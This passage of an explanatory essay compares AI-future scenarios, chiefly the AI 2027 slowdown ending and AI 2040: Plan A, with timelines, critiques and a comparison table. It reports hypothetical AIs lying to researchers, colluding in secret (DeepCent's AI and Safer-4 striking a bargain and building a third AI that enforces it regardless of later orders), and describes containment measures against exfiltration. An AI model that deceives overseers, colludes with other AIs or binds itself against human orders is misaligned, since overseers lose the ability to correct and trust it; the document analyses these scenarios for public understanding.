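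In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the researchers' warning to the *New York Times*. The White House sets up a committee of company managers and government officials, and OpenBrain's chief executive suggests adding safety training while continuing at almost full speed. The committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. The scenario's two endings split at this vote, and two changed votes would have led to the other one. *AI 2027* notes in its summary that the people who make the decision stand to lose a lot of power if they slow their own research.

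The next steps depend on researchers being able to question Agent-4 more easily than they can understand it. OpenBrain cuts off the private channel that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. Researchers then question isolated earlier versions about their work and get contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

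In November the president uses emergency powers to close the projects of five American rivals and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent, which gives it a chance to regain its lead. In December the US and China consider a joint slowdown, but neither wants to be seen giving in, so they do nothing. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but can't risk stopping, so it adopts a quick fix that doesn't work.

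Even in the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives six months after the vote, and by then competition is setting the pace again. By January 2028, OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is readable and aligned. Safer-3 follows in February, and the president decides to try to defeat China rather than make a deal. Safer-4, a superintelligence, exists by April. AI systems have written most of the case for its safety, and some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind.

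In July 2028, DeepCent's misaligned AI secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 agrees and tells the White House. The two AIs design a third, whose top priority is to enforce their bargain regardless of any later orders. The Chinese government thinks it has signed a peace treaty. Around 2030, AI systems on both sides help overthrow the Chinese government, and most countries then join a world government under obvious American control. Poverty and many diseases disappear, but the outcome reflects the values of whoever controls Safer-4.

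A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, including the president, initially controls the AI. They must all approve changes to its written rules, and each can read the others' conversations with it, so none can plot in secret. They allow a mostly fair election in November 2028. The scenario leaves open whether they later return their power to democratic institutions or keep it indefinitely.

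*AI 2027* describes its slowdown ending as a forecast of how people might "muddle through" with a lot of luck, and says that it makes optimistic technical assumptions. The paper favors slowing down over racing but doesn't endorse many of the other choices made in that ending. A note says the slowdown ending was harder to write than the other one because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

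The weakest step is the alignment of Safer-2 only three months after the vote. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo doubted that three months would be enough to solve alignment ("When has that ever been the case?") and thought it would probably take more than a year.

### A deal that lasts until 2040

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, appeared that month and is a recommendation. In it, a deal between the US and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the transition over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

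| Date | What happens | Decision on which the outcome turns |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | AI disrupts some professions and becomes the main issue in the American election | Politicians treat the danger as real |
| 2029 | The US and China agree on a deal, then pause AI development for about six months while they install monitoring | The US lets China check that it is complying |
| Early 2030s | Companies train better models in monitored data centres, and both countries raise a limit on capability together | Regulators reject systems that are too dangerous |
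| 2033–35 | An annual payment to every citizen rises from $25,000 to $1.6 million, adjusted for falling prices | Governments share the gains |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at AI as capable as the best human experts, and by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs | Nobody goes further before solving alignment |
| 2040 | Aligned AI takes over the ultimate powers of government, and superintelligence follows | People judge correctly that the AI is aligned |

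This scenario comes closest of the five to a controlled singularity. At the fastest permitted rate, the economy doubles every year, but governments choose that rate and can extend the second pause for as long as alignment takes. They also have a reason to keep their growth rates similar. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase more than ninefold in ten years.

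Alexander (2026), who helped to write both scenarios, explains in *Introducing Plan A* how the deal is supposed to work without trust. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and most existing chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of the chips and move them to sites where each country's auditors can inspect the other's. It calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

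This is one of Alexander's reasons for not waiting much longer than 2040. Arms agreements also tend to collapse eventually, better technology will make dangerous AI possible on equipment too small to monitor, and other threats such as nuclear war and engineered diseases continue during the wait. But he would accept a wait until 2100 once aligned AI had removed most of these dangers.

While the pause lasts, the expert-level AIs work on alignment in guarded data centres. AIs from other companies and countries watch them, people test the security by trying to break it, and the network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. The AIs don't have to be fully aligned at first, as long as people can contain them and get useful research out of them. Later, each country either gives its AIs its own values or leaves the choice to companies and individuals, and the AIs bargain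 over conflicts between those values.

If the deal failed, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. Plan A therefore puts new data centres where the rival can destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, or gives the rival a switch that disables them. This addresses the problem that growing compute causes in Gan's model of agreements. But for a decade, each country's rival would be able to disable or destroy its most valuable machines, including during crises that have nothing to do with AI. Kokotajlo himself says a war over Taiwan could end the deal.

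The plan also requires companies to publish nearly everything about how they train AI, though customers' conversations would stay private. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that people could then learn what is frightening and stop doing it. Openness would also expose hidden loyalties in a model and let slower companies catch up. However, it would also give secret projects better algorithms and let small machines run dangerous AI sooner. Kokotajlo replies that security is now so poor that China probably gets the algorithms anyway. He argued for this rule against co-authors who thought ordinary audits might be enough, and he thinks it is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen.

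### The odds, and who would hold the power

The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. Together, these figures give the plan about a 4 to 17 per cent chance of happening and avoiding catastrophe. Kokotajlo recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He told Lawfare that the scenario is deliberately a bit optimistic, since it assumes that the government follows the authors' recommendations.

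Critics doubt that assumption. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought most politicians would see AI and China as unrelated issues, and that a government which did believe in superintelligence would seize the AI companies instead of regulating them. In the Effective Altruism Forum's *ai 2040 plan a thread*, another reader thought much of the scenario too far out to persuade officials. Kokotajlo has since come to think the US should regulate its own companies before asking China to do the same, because the offer would be more credible and the benefits would start sooner.

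His team has also run about a hundred exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In most, the players race, and misaligned AI could easily take over by the end. About ten began with the US and China already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in roughly two of these, governments limited compute without making research transparent, little alignment research got done, and a new administration then raced ahead, with disastrous results. In another, alignment worked, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader. These games are weak evidence about real governments, because there were only about ten and the players take these dangers seriously, but they are useful for finding ways such a plan could fail.

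Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, asked whether the plan would help such a president by letting two governments decide which algorithms are safe and who may use how much compute. Kokotajlo strongly disagreed, arguing that the greatest danger is a single army of superintelligences with no rival, which an intelligence explosion could create. Plan A forbids such explosions and has several companies in several countries reach the same level. He added that the plan has no global regulator, since each country regulates its own companies in full view of the others.

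This is a good answer to the fear that one company or country will dominate the rest. It is a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues' worry about gradual disempowerment, because nearly all Americans in the scenario end up living on a payment from the state. Kokotajlo lists the same danger among his five biggest worries, and relies on the payment and on competition among AI companies to contain it.

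### How the five compare

| Scenario | Who sets the pace | What stops a runaway | How values enter | Least supported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification (1993) | Nobody in particular | Only the need to include a person in each improvement | Enhanced people keep their own | People remain useful partners for better machines |
| AI Nanny (2012) | The nanny, for up to 200 years | Worldwide surveillance and robots | The builders fix its goals | The builders align it at the first attempt |
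| *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) | AI companies and their customers | Nothing specific | Alignment with what people collectively want | Alignment is ready before superintelligence |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending (2025) | A small committee, under pressure from China | A return to a weaker model with readable reasoning | The committee approves the AI's written rules | Researchers produce an aligned AI in three months |
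| *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) | The US and China together | A shared limit on capability, and new chips that rivals can destroy | Countries, companies or individuals choose, and AIs bargain | Rivals keep an intrusive deal for a decade |

All five scenarios depend on minds more capable than today's people to finish the work, so they also depend on somebody correctly judging that those minds can be trusted. They differ most in how many powerful AIs there should be. Goertzel wants one, so that nobody can compete with it. The slowdown ending merges most American AI into one project, but Plan A, largely by the same authors, describes such a monopoly as one of the main dangers.

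They also differ on when the public should get access. Altman would share superintelligence after solving alignment. Plan A would spread weaker systems widely beforehand, partly so that no company or government is far ahead when superintelligence arrives.

Human control also doesn't last as long as the scenarios' hopeful tone suggests. Goertzel's AI nanny takes over at once and later gives way to another AI. In *AI 2027*, by April 2028 the researchers can no longer follow their machines' work. In Plan A, people keep running everyday policy after 2040, but an AI controls the nuclear weapons and can refuse an order to launch them. Altman describes no such handover, but he also doesn't explain how people would supervise a superintelligence.
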